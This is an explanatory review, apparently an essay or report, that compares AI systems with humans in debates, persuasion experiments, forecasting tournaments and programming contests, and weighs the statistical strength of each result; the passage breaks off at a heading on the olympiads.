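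Project Debater predates today's chatbots and worked differently from them. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) explain in *An autonomous debating system* that it searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that supported or opposed the motion. It combined these with general arguments that people had written or edited in advance, matched its replies to claims it detected in the opponent's speech, and arranged everything with a template. IBM chose the motion, but the developers had never used it in training.

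The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019) gives the votes before and after the debate. The last row of the table shows what the final vote would have been if the two sides had been equally persuasive, each converting a quarter of its opponents and a quarter of the undecided.

| | For subsidies (Project Debater) | Against (Natarajan) | Undecided or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
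| Before the debate | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| After the debate | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| After a debate between equally persuasive sides | 64.5% | 31.5% | 4% |

Natarajan won because support for his side rose by 17 points, although more than twice as many people still agreed with the machine's side. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI takes on world-class debater in argument about preschool* (2019) called the result an apparent draw because support for each side had changed by 17 points, but the machine's side had lost support.

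The rule put Project Debater at a disadvantage. As Slonim and colleagues point out, Project Debater could win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over 87%. In the last row of the table, Natarajan gains 18.5 points and wins easily, even though neither side is more persuasive. The real totals could also have come from a debate in which Natarajan converted 22% of Project Debater's supporters and Project Debater converted nobody. The totals therefore cannot show who argued more persuasively.

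*Winning a Debate* found the same problem in an analysis of 88 Intelligence Squared debates. In six, the official loser had won over a larger share of both its opponents and the undecided. In a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, for example, the side in favour began with 57% support. It converted 44% of its opponents and lost only 26% of its own supporters to them, but its total fell by one point while the other side's rose by ten. Sides in favour that began with at least 60% support won only one of seven debates. The sample is small, though, and sides opposing a motion showed no such pattern when they began far ahead.

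The audience also knew which side was the machine. Project Debater spoke in a female voice from a black column on the stage, and it opened with a joke that Natarajan had probably never debated a machine. The event was part of IBM's own conference. *IBM’s AI ‘Miss Debater’ Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* (Carville and Kahn, 2019) describes an audience of journalists, technology insiders and software engineers, who might have favoured the machine or judged it more strictly. Government Technology's *Human bests IBM's Project Debater AI in public showdown* reports that 416 of about 700 spectators voted both times.

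A second poll asked who had better enriched the audience's knowledge. Almost 60% chose the machine and about 20% chose Natarajan, according to Synced (2019). The machine therefore won this poll but lost on opinion change with the same audience. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* reports that in two debates before smaller audiences in 2018, the machine had won one and nearly tied the other.

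Slonim and colleagues also ran a blind test on many more topics. They collected opening speeches on 78 motions from Project Debater, other automatic systems and expert human debaters. Fifteen online raters read each speech without knowing its source. Project Debater clearly beat the other automatic systems and came close to the human experts, but the experts still scored significantly higher. Because the raters read the speeches, a human speaker's voice and timing could not have produced the experts' lead. The test covered only opening speeches, so it did not compare how well the machine and the experts answered an opponent.

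### Anonymised debates with a language model

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in complete debates without revealing which side was the AI. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, faced 20 experienced human debaters in a total of 100 six-turn debates. Five raters read or heard each anonymised debate, chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

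The model won 51.2% of the verdicts, which would be 256 out of 500. Raters of the same debate may often agree, so 500 verdicts carry less information than 500 separate debates would. If they always agreed, the uncertainty would be about ten percentage points in either direction. The result suggests the model was roughly level with these debaters, but it cannot show which side was slightly better.

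The model ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score but won only about half the verdicts. It usually scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence, originality and how convincing the arguments were. Raters may have given presentation less weight when they chose a winner, which could explain why the model did better on scores than on verdicts. Its exact rank is uncertain because the humans averaged only about five debates each, so one or two bad debates could move a person several places.

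Raters also reported their views on the motion before and after each debate. These views tended to move towards the side they picked as the winner, whether that was the model or a human. The winner may have persuaded them, or they may have picked the side they had come to agree with. Either way, a judge's verdict and change of opinion are not fully independent measures.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

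*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of AI against skilled persuaders, reports four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 participants. None of the experiments had an opposing speaker. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a human or an AI system that argued for the position, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between participants who heard the arguments and the control group, adjusted for starting views.

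The AI systems were leading models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told them to persuade mainly by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

The human side included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. They voted on which policy positions everyone would argue and were paid to research them for about eight hours. They could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI. They were far better prepared than the people in most comparisons with AI.

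| Human persuaders | How they qualified or prepared | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | No selection or preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected online workers | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Competition record, paid research and practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
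| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI led on all ten policy positions, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. No individual human reliably did better than the AI average. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the first two experiments, although the statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group average.

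The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. The AI's 4.1-point lead after coaching, shown in the table, comes from the second experiment alone. The comparable lead before coaching was 6.0 points, from the first experiment alone. The 4.6 in the table combines AI results from three experiments.

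The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Donating is a real choice rather than a stated opinion, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than agreeing to a monthly donation.

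The effects mostly faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The AI still led by 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later showed no detectable effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. They also did not ask participants to guess, because most took part several times and the question could have influenced later conversations. But the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second, so some participants probably guessed that it was an AI. When the researchers made the AI write more slowly and briefly, participants rated it as more human-like. It is unclear whether suspicion would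 have helped or hurt the AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

The persuader had no opponent, so these experiments did not test one of a champion debater's main skills, spotting weaknesses in a rival's case and explaining them to an audience. Someone persuaded by 300 words in favour of a policy might have changed their mind again after reading a good reply. The human persuaders were also strangers to their audience and communicated by text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the results may not apply to people the audience already knows and trusts, or to other professionals such as experienced negotiators.

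*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts the experimental results but argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside studies. The researchers paid participants to spend several minutes in a conversation, whereas a political campaign must first get people's attention. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also doubts that the advantage extends outside the lab.

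### When the AI had to write at human speed

In the second experiment, the researchers also tested an AI whose messages had to match the elite debaters' in average length and speed, about 55 words every 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an uncertainty range from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. The unconstrained AI did 4.2 points better than the constrained one.

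Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information explains most of the difference. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, those that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. However, the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, and the coached debaters gained little from adding more. There were signs of a similar pattern in Project Debater's earlier results. Across 36 motions its developers examined closely, the speeches with the highest ratings had nearly twice as many words as those with the lowest, although the low-rated group also contained the most serious errors.

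Whether the AI's lead reflects a real capability depends on whether speed and volume count as part of persuasion, and there are good reasons to think they do. A company or campaign using an AI system would have no reason to slow it down, and the person it talks to receives all the information it provides. It is also difficult to find dozens of relevant claims and fit them to someone's objections within seconds. Some human contests already reward speed. Competitors in American policy debate often speak extremely fast to fit in more arguments, a practice called spreading.

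Typing may instead have handicapped the humans. The elite debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, they could have said nearly 240 words in that time, much closer to the AI's 294. The researchers also stopped people from copying and pasting, or from typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may have slowed people down. In real life, a canvasser could paste in prepared answers. A spoken debate with equal time for each side, like the one in 2019, would remove much of the AI's advantage in word count.

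The experiments show that AI was more persuasive than these experts in typed conversations without limits on speed or length, but not that it would be more persuasive with the same number of words. Similarly, the score of OpenAI's o1-ioi at the programming olympiad depended heavily on how many submissions the system could make.

Even so, a tie with coached elite debaters is a strong result for the constrained AI. It may also understate what AI can do in short messages, because the model was still following a strategy based on giving a lot of information, and one designed for brevity might have worked better. The experiment also limited length and speed together, so it's unclear which mattered more. Letting the AI send long messages at a human pace would help separate the two effects.

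### DeepDebater and its AI judge

Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, report a much larger margin over human work. Their system, DeepDebater, produces all the speeches for an American policy debate, in which one team proposes a plan and the other attacks it. It draws on more than three million pieces of evidence that human debaters had prepared for tournaments. It won 17 of 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases.

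Google's Gemini, a language model, judged these rounds. Its verdicts are weaker evidence than human ones because AI judges may prefer the way other models write. In the blind comparison of stories described earlier, language models strongly favoured AI stories, while human readers saw little difference. Roush and colleagues also tried Claude and GPT-4.1 as judges and reported similar win rates of 80% and 83%, but all three models may share these preferences. The 83% also cannot come from 20 win-or-lose decisions, since each would be worth five percentage points.

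The human side was also at a disadvantage because people had written its cases in advance. No human debater defended them or adapted to DeepDebater's attacks, so the win rate does not show how the system would do against a live team.

Five experienced debate coaches judged some of DeepDebater's work without knowing its source. They rated the quality of its arguments at 4.32 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.65 for human-written ones. This is better evidence of how people view the system's arguments, but each comparison used only three arguments from each side, and the coaches did not judge whole debates.

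### Winning an argument and being right

Debaters usually have to defend whichever side they are given, so a win is weak evidence that their side is correct. Researchers often assign sides to AI debaters too. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) make winning the main objective and forbid debaters from conceding. Natarajan's victory is not evidence that preschool subsidies are bad policy, and he might well have won arguing for them if the audience had initially opposed them.

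Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract claims from the conversations and check them against evidence from the web. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

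This finding complicates the distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them. Participants in these experiments could read every claim, but few could have checked 37 of them during a 14-minute chat. A persuader can therefore unintentionally mislead people by making more claims than they can assess.

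An opponent can help with this problem. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure judges' accuracy. Human judges were right 78% of the time with a single AI adviser, and they did better when two AI debaters argued for opposite answers. Making the debaters more persuasive raised judges' accuracy, because it helped the debater with the correct answer more than the one with the wrong answer. Making a single adviser more persuasive lowered accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants heard only one side, so their position was more like that of the judges with a single adviser.

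In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested AI judges on problems in code, logic and mathematics. They found that debate worked better than a single adviser only when the judge was capable enough. A persuasive system is therefore most likely to mislead people who hear no opposing case or cannot assess the arguments. This is a particular concern when those people are evaluating the system itself.

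## Forecasting tournaments, scored by what happens

Forecasting tournaments score predictions against later events, so a persuasive argument earns no points. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable predictions from specialists in the 1980s, after noticing that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war. The specialists' predictions were barely better than chance. Harford sees a similar use for forecasting as a test of AI, because language models, like the experts, are good at producing plausible justifications for what they say.

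Forecasting tournaments don't need a blind judge. When Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the average US price of regular petrol in April 2026, the answer, $4.103 a gallon, came from official statistics, and no one's attitude to AI could change it. A model also couldn't have memorised the price in training, because the price didn't exist yet when the forecasters answered. People still write the questions and rule on unclear cases. In spring 2026 Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its tournament for bots, but annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score.

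### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Metaculus asked whether Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, and the answer was yes. A forecast of 80% would have scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, or (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the answer had been no. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A third of the yes-or-no questions in that spring's tournament resolved yes, so someone who said 33% every time would have averaged about 0.22 without knowing anything about the subjects.

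Metaculus's head-to-head score compares two forecasters on the same question. If the answer is yes, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the answer is no, the formula uses the probabilities they gave to no. Suppose the bots had said 80% on the Anthropic question and the professionals 70%. The bots would have scored 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about +13. Had the answer been no, they would have scored 100 × ln(0.2/0.3), or about −41.

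Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* has no separate entry for the head-to-head score, but the formula follows from its definition of the peer score. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, and their peer score is 100 times the average difference between their log score and everyone else's. With only two forecasters, this is the head-to-head formula.

Both the Brier score and the log score are "proper", meaning forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. They differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the log score has no lower limit, so Metaculus restricts yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not.

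### Ten professionals against ten bots

Since 2024 Metaculus has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, automated systems that people build around language models. It chooses the professionals for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In 2026 each team had ten members.

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, each week Metaculus drew some of the bots' upcoming questions at random and gave them to the professionals, who had three days to answer each one. The professionals could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of the three days and could not see what the professionals had written, so no bot could match the professionals by copying them.

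In spring, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. For the bot team, Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions, and it then compared the teams on the 99. Picking bots by their results on those 99 would have favoured ones that had been lucky there. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

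The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score against the professionals in every season with such a comparison, as reported by Metaculus and by Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each score into the percentage difference between the probabilities that the bots and the professionals typically gave the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' probability was typically 18% lower.

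| Season | Bot team's score | 95% uncertainty range | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |
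| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) | 0.3% lower |

The bots' improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be due to chance. Better models probably explain much of it. The ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey had all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model. The software around the models also seems to matter more than it did. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which give different models the same short prompt and a summary of the news. The best of these ranked second of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The near-level scores in 2026 therefore came from a team of specialised systems, and a single chatbot might do worse.

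### Why a small gap is not a tie

The difference between the teams was not statistically significant in either season of 2026. For summer, Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time. The result is consistent with the teams being equally good, but also with a moderate lead for either one. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise, since the p-value implies an uncertainty of about six points in both directions, compared with less than four in spring.

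In the fourth quarter of 2024 the bots trailed by 8.9 points, and that gap was not significant either. They lost clearly in each of the next two quarters, so the lack of a significant gap did not mean they had caught up.

To support a claim of equality, someone would have to decide in advance the largest gap that would be unimportant, then show that the whole uncertainty range lies within that limit. With a limit of five points, the spring result would just pass and the summer result would fail. Reliably detecting a gap as small as spring's 1.25 points would take well over a thousand shared questions if scores varied between questions as much as they did in spring.

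An average score also doesn't show how often each side won. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, according to Metaculus, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. That does not prove the professionals were better, because a forecaster can win often by being slightly overconfident. Someone who says 95% about events that happen 90% of the time will beat a rival who says 90% on nine questions in ten, but will lose so heavily on the tenth that the rival finishes ahead.

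### Team and individual rankings

People look much better in individual rankings. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in Metaculus's spring ranking. In summer they took six, including the first four.

Combining forecasts explains much of the difference. Different bots make different mistakes, so taking the median of several forecasts cancels some of them out. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The professionals probably gain less from being combined, because they have seen one another's forecasts and each one's answer includes some of the group's knowledge, while each bot forecasts alone. Adding weak bots cancels the benefit, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

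Individual places also exaggerate small differences. The leading professional in spring averaged 25.3 peer points per question and the highest bot, in tenth place, averaged 20.5. Each figure was uncertain by about six points either way. Places are based on total points, so they also depend on how many questions a forecaster answers. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had a higher average than six of the ten professionals but answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th.

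### The open Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about $5,000 in prizes. *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a system from Mantic, a British start-up, surprised people by finishing eighth among about 550 entrants in summer 2025. Mantic's system came fourth that autumn. In spring 2026, a system from another start-up, Preseen, came third, behind two people.

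De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that, as of 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes was in first place in the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. The Cup was still under way, so these standings do not establish that a bot won. De Neufville works with Preseen and has an interest in AI forecasting, but he calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

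His caution is reasonable, because a Cup has only about 50 or 60 questions and one of them can change the order at the top. On 20 August laertes led the second-placed forecaster by 40 points. If one contestant gives 90% to something that happens, another gives 60%, and neither changes their forecast while the question is open, they finish about 40 points apart on that question alone. Several companies also enter bots, and the bot that places highest gets the attention.

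The spring result doesn't show that the two people ahead of Preseen's system were better forecasters, because luck could explain their lead. It is also too weak to show that they and the system were equally good, so Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* went too far in inferring from it that humans and AI were realistically in "a statistical dead heat".

Participation affects the rankings as much as luck does. Entrants score zero on any question they skip and for the time before their first forecast on a question. Many people answer only a few questions, so a bot that answers everything easily outranks most of them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports how Metaculus's own simple bots ranked among all entrants and among those who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

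| Cup | Highest-placed AI system | Metaculus's bot, among all entrants | The same bot, among frequent forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 8th | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | 4th | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 3rd | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026, Metaculus's bot thus ranked in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of those who took part regularly. The specialised system that finished third also beat nearly all the regular participants, so its high rank doesn't depend on counting occasional entrants.

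The Cup also separates people from machines less clearly than the professional comparison does. Metaculus's scoring guide explains that entrants could do fairly well by copying the Community Prediction, a median of everyone's forecasts, so many tournaments hide it at first. Once it is visible, both people and bots can use it. De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so some human entrants are human-AI teams.

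### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Tetlock called a select group of people with real forecasting skill "superforecasters". He is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose ForecastBench project compares AI systems with these superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that the best system, from a company called Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A group's median usually beats most of its members, so matching it is harder than matching one typical superforecaster.

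An earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future*, quoted two predictions of when AI would match top human forecasters. Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. If the July finding holds up, Cowen's prediction was much closer.

Software generates half of the test's questions by filling in templates with data from sources such as Yahoo! Finance, Wikipedia and the economic database FRED. A question might ask about the later value of a data series. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these dataset questions in May 2026. The other questions come from prediction platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these market questions, the first named AI system the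 institute had seen do so. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions suit a machine that can look up a lot of past data.

The weakest part of the comparison is the age of the human baseline. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different, later questions. A lower Brier score on the later questions could mean that the systems are better or that the questions are easier. The institute adjusts for the estimated difficulty of the questions, but acknowledges that this extrapolation "grows less reliable over time". It planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026. A comparison on the same questions, like the one Metaculus runs, would make this adjustment unnecessary.

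Harford reports scores on ForecastBench's index, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. In autumn 2026 the superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general language models just over 61. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

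However, the index is a poor guide to progress over time. *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the scale had moved, even though their underlying adjusted score had not changed.

The same analysis raises a more serious problem with the market questions. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, which already combines the opinions of many traders. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore do well on these questions by repeating the price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with market prices. This does not show that Cassi's system copies the price, but the system's rank cannot show how much information it adds. Scoring each system by its improvement on the price,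 or withholding the price, would test that.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer, also objects that some market questions are dataset questions. Its example is whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. A sports database can settle that question afterwards, but answering it beforehand still requires a forecast. The objection is stronger when applied to range, because skill at predicting goals and temperatures may not carry over to an unfamiliar political crisis with little data.

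There is some evidence that performance depends on the kind of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on these. He also says that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would, within the year, solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. AI had done so by November. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so one such miss is unremarkable, but Alexander describes a repeated pattern.

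### Tests on events that have already happened

Live tournaments are slow. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, and a question about 2030 takes years to resolve. Developers can get a result within hours by backtesting, which means asking the system to answer questions that have already resolved as if it were an earlier date. But backtesting brings back the contamination that live forecasting avoids.

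Suppose a developer tests a system in December 2026 on the question about April's petrol price, telling it to use only information from before April. The answer can reach the system in several ways:

- The model may have learned the price in training, if its training data include anything written after April.
- A search may return a page first published in March and updated in May, which a filter based on publication dates would let through.
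- An article about something else may reveal the answer in passing, for instance by comparing June's prices with April's.

The choice of questions can leak information even if the system sees no later text. Someone writing questions in December about the previous spring will tend to think of events that became news. They may ask about a coup that happened and forget the many countries where a coup seemed possible but did not occur. A system could then score well by guessing that unusual events took place. Metaculus's questions do not have this bias, because the people writing them cannot know the answers either.

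A developer who tries 50 versions of a system on the same past questions and keeps the best one is selecting partly for luck on those questions. Metaculus avoids this mistake by choosing its bot team on a separate set of questions.

These errors mostly make a system look better than it is, and nobody can correct for them without knowing how much information leaked. Reading the system's reasoning may not reveal the leak, because a model that has partly memorized an outcome can still produce a sensible argument for it. The comparison with human forecasters is also unfair if they answered before the event and the system answered after it. A claim that a system beats superforecasters therefore deserves much less weight if it rests on resolved questions than if it rests on a live tournament.

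Backtests are still useful for comparing versions of a system. Researchers can save web pages while a question is open and later give the same pages to each model. This prevents leaks through search, but a newer model may have learned the outcome in training. To check for this, researchers can ask the model, without search, about events before and after the end of its training data. If accuracy drops sharply at that date on questions of similar difficulty, memory probably raised the earlier scores.

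## Programming and mathematics contests, scored by tests or mark schemes

Programming and mathematics contests, unlike forecasting questions, have answers that the organisers know in advance, so they keep the problems secret until the contest begins to stop entrants memorising the answers. AI systems now beat the best human entrants in several of these contests. Doubts remain about how many attempts the systems made, how much computing power they used and how closely the new problems resembled old ones.

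### Hidden tests, numerical targets and marked proofs

Contestants at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) cannot see the test cases that decide their scores, and their programs must be fast as well as correct. ICPC, unlike the IOI, gives no credit to a program that passes only some of the tests. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes a November 2026 problem on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Contestants must find which two of up to 100,000 long strings, all built from a single text, share the longest beginning. There can be about five billion pairs, so a program that compares them all runs out of time.

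The Japanese contest organiser AtCoder also holds heuristic contests, in which nobody knows the best possible answer. In one, contestants had to plan how to produce machines that make apples, and machines that make those machines. Any valid plan earned a score, and better plans ranked higher.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), human graders award up to seven points for each proof. Two graders may disagree about whether to deduct a point for a gap in an argument, but a proof earns nothing extra for elegance, so the graders' taste has little effect on the score.

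### The ICPC World Finals

In September 2025, 139 university teams met in Baku for the ICPC World Finals. Each team had three students, one shared computer and five hours to solve 12 problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, an OpenAI system solved all 12, the best university team solved 11 and a Google system solved 10.

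The ten problems Google's system solved included Problem C, which no university team solved. It asks how far to open each duct in a network so that a set of reservoirs fills as quickly as possible. A duct can be partly open, so there are infinitely many settings and a program cannot try them all. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Google's system solved it within half an hour. Human teams solved both of the problems that the system missed.

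Neither system counted in the student ranking. Google's entry ran remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. OpenAI received the problems in the same PDF as the teams and sent its programs to an official judge. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*, reports that these programs were judged with the same test cases, memory limits and hardware as the students'. However, a commenter on jonathanirvings's Codeforces blog quoted a description of OpenAI's team as "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", and suspected that OpenAI had better conditions than Google. The organisers confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but, as Lin and Cheng note, did not validate the system or process behind them.

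OpenAI's entry combined GPT-5, which was already public, with an experimental model. Both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison, said that the first submission was correct for 11 problems and that the hardest problem took nine submissions. Eight wrong submissions would add 160 penalty minutes, but ICPC ranks teams first by problems solved and only then by time, so OpenAI's entry would still have come first.

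Both companies described their results as places or medals, which depend heavily on speed. The fourth-placed team solved nine problems and won gold. The 13th-placed team also solved nine but was slower and won no medal, according to the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025). The number of problems solved is therefore a better guide to what a system can do.

The 2025 finals are still the most recent. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates of the next finals as 15 to 20 November 2026, but ICPC now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

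### From a human win to a clean sweep at AtCoder

In the heuristic division of the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat an OpenAI model over ten hours. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked without human help and finished ahead of every other finalist. OpenAI sponsored the event. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* puts Dębiak's lead at about 9.5% of points on a single problem, and the same difference in ability could produce a much larger or smaller gap on another. Dębiak was exhausted, having hardly slept during three days of contests, according to heise's *AI loses in coding duel*.

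That December, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, the apple-machine problem, against 804 human participants. It submitted nothing for the first two hours of the four-hour contest, then immediately took the lead. The problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, had expected the task to be hard for language models because it seemed to need insight gained from experiment. He found that the agent had tried a vast number of variations and discovered a method he had not anticipated. He still thought people had done better at constructing an initial plan step by step.

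Sakana AI's agent had entered earlier contests in the series with AtCoder's permission, so its record includes its losses as well as this first win. It ranked 66th among active users by overall rating. At that point it could beat everyone on a suitable problem, but it did not do so regularly.

OpenAI won both divisions of the 2026 World Tour Finals. For the heuristic division, the organisers had chosen a problem they expected to favour people. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guessed roughly that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score. In the algorithm division, where problems have exact answers, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300.

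The system did not always struggle with the same problems as people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, no human solved problems C or E. The system solved A, B and C quickly but needed about three hours for D and longer for E. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. The system therefore improved a great deal in the year after Dębiak's win, though OpenAI again sponsored the event and did not disclose how much computing power it used.

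### The two olympiads

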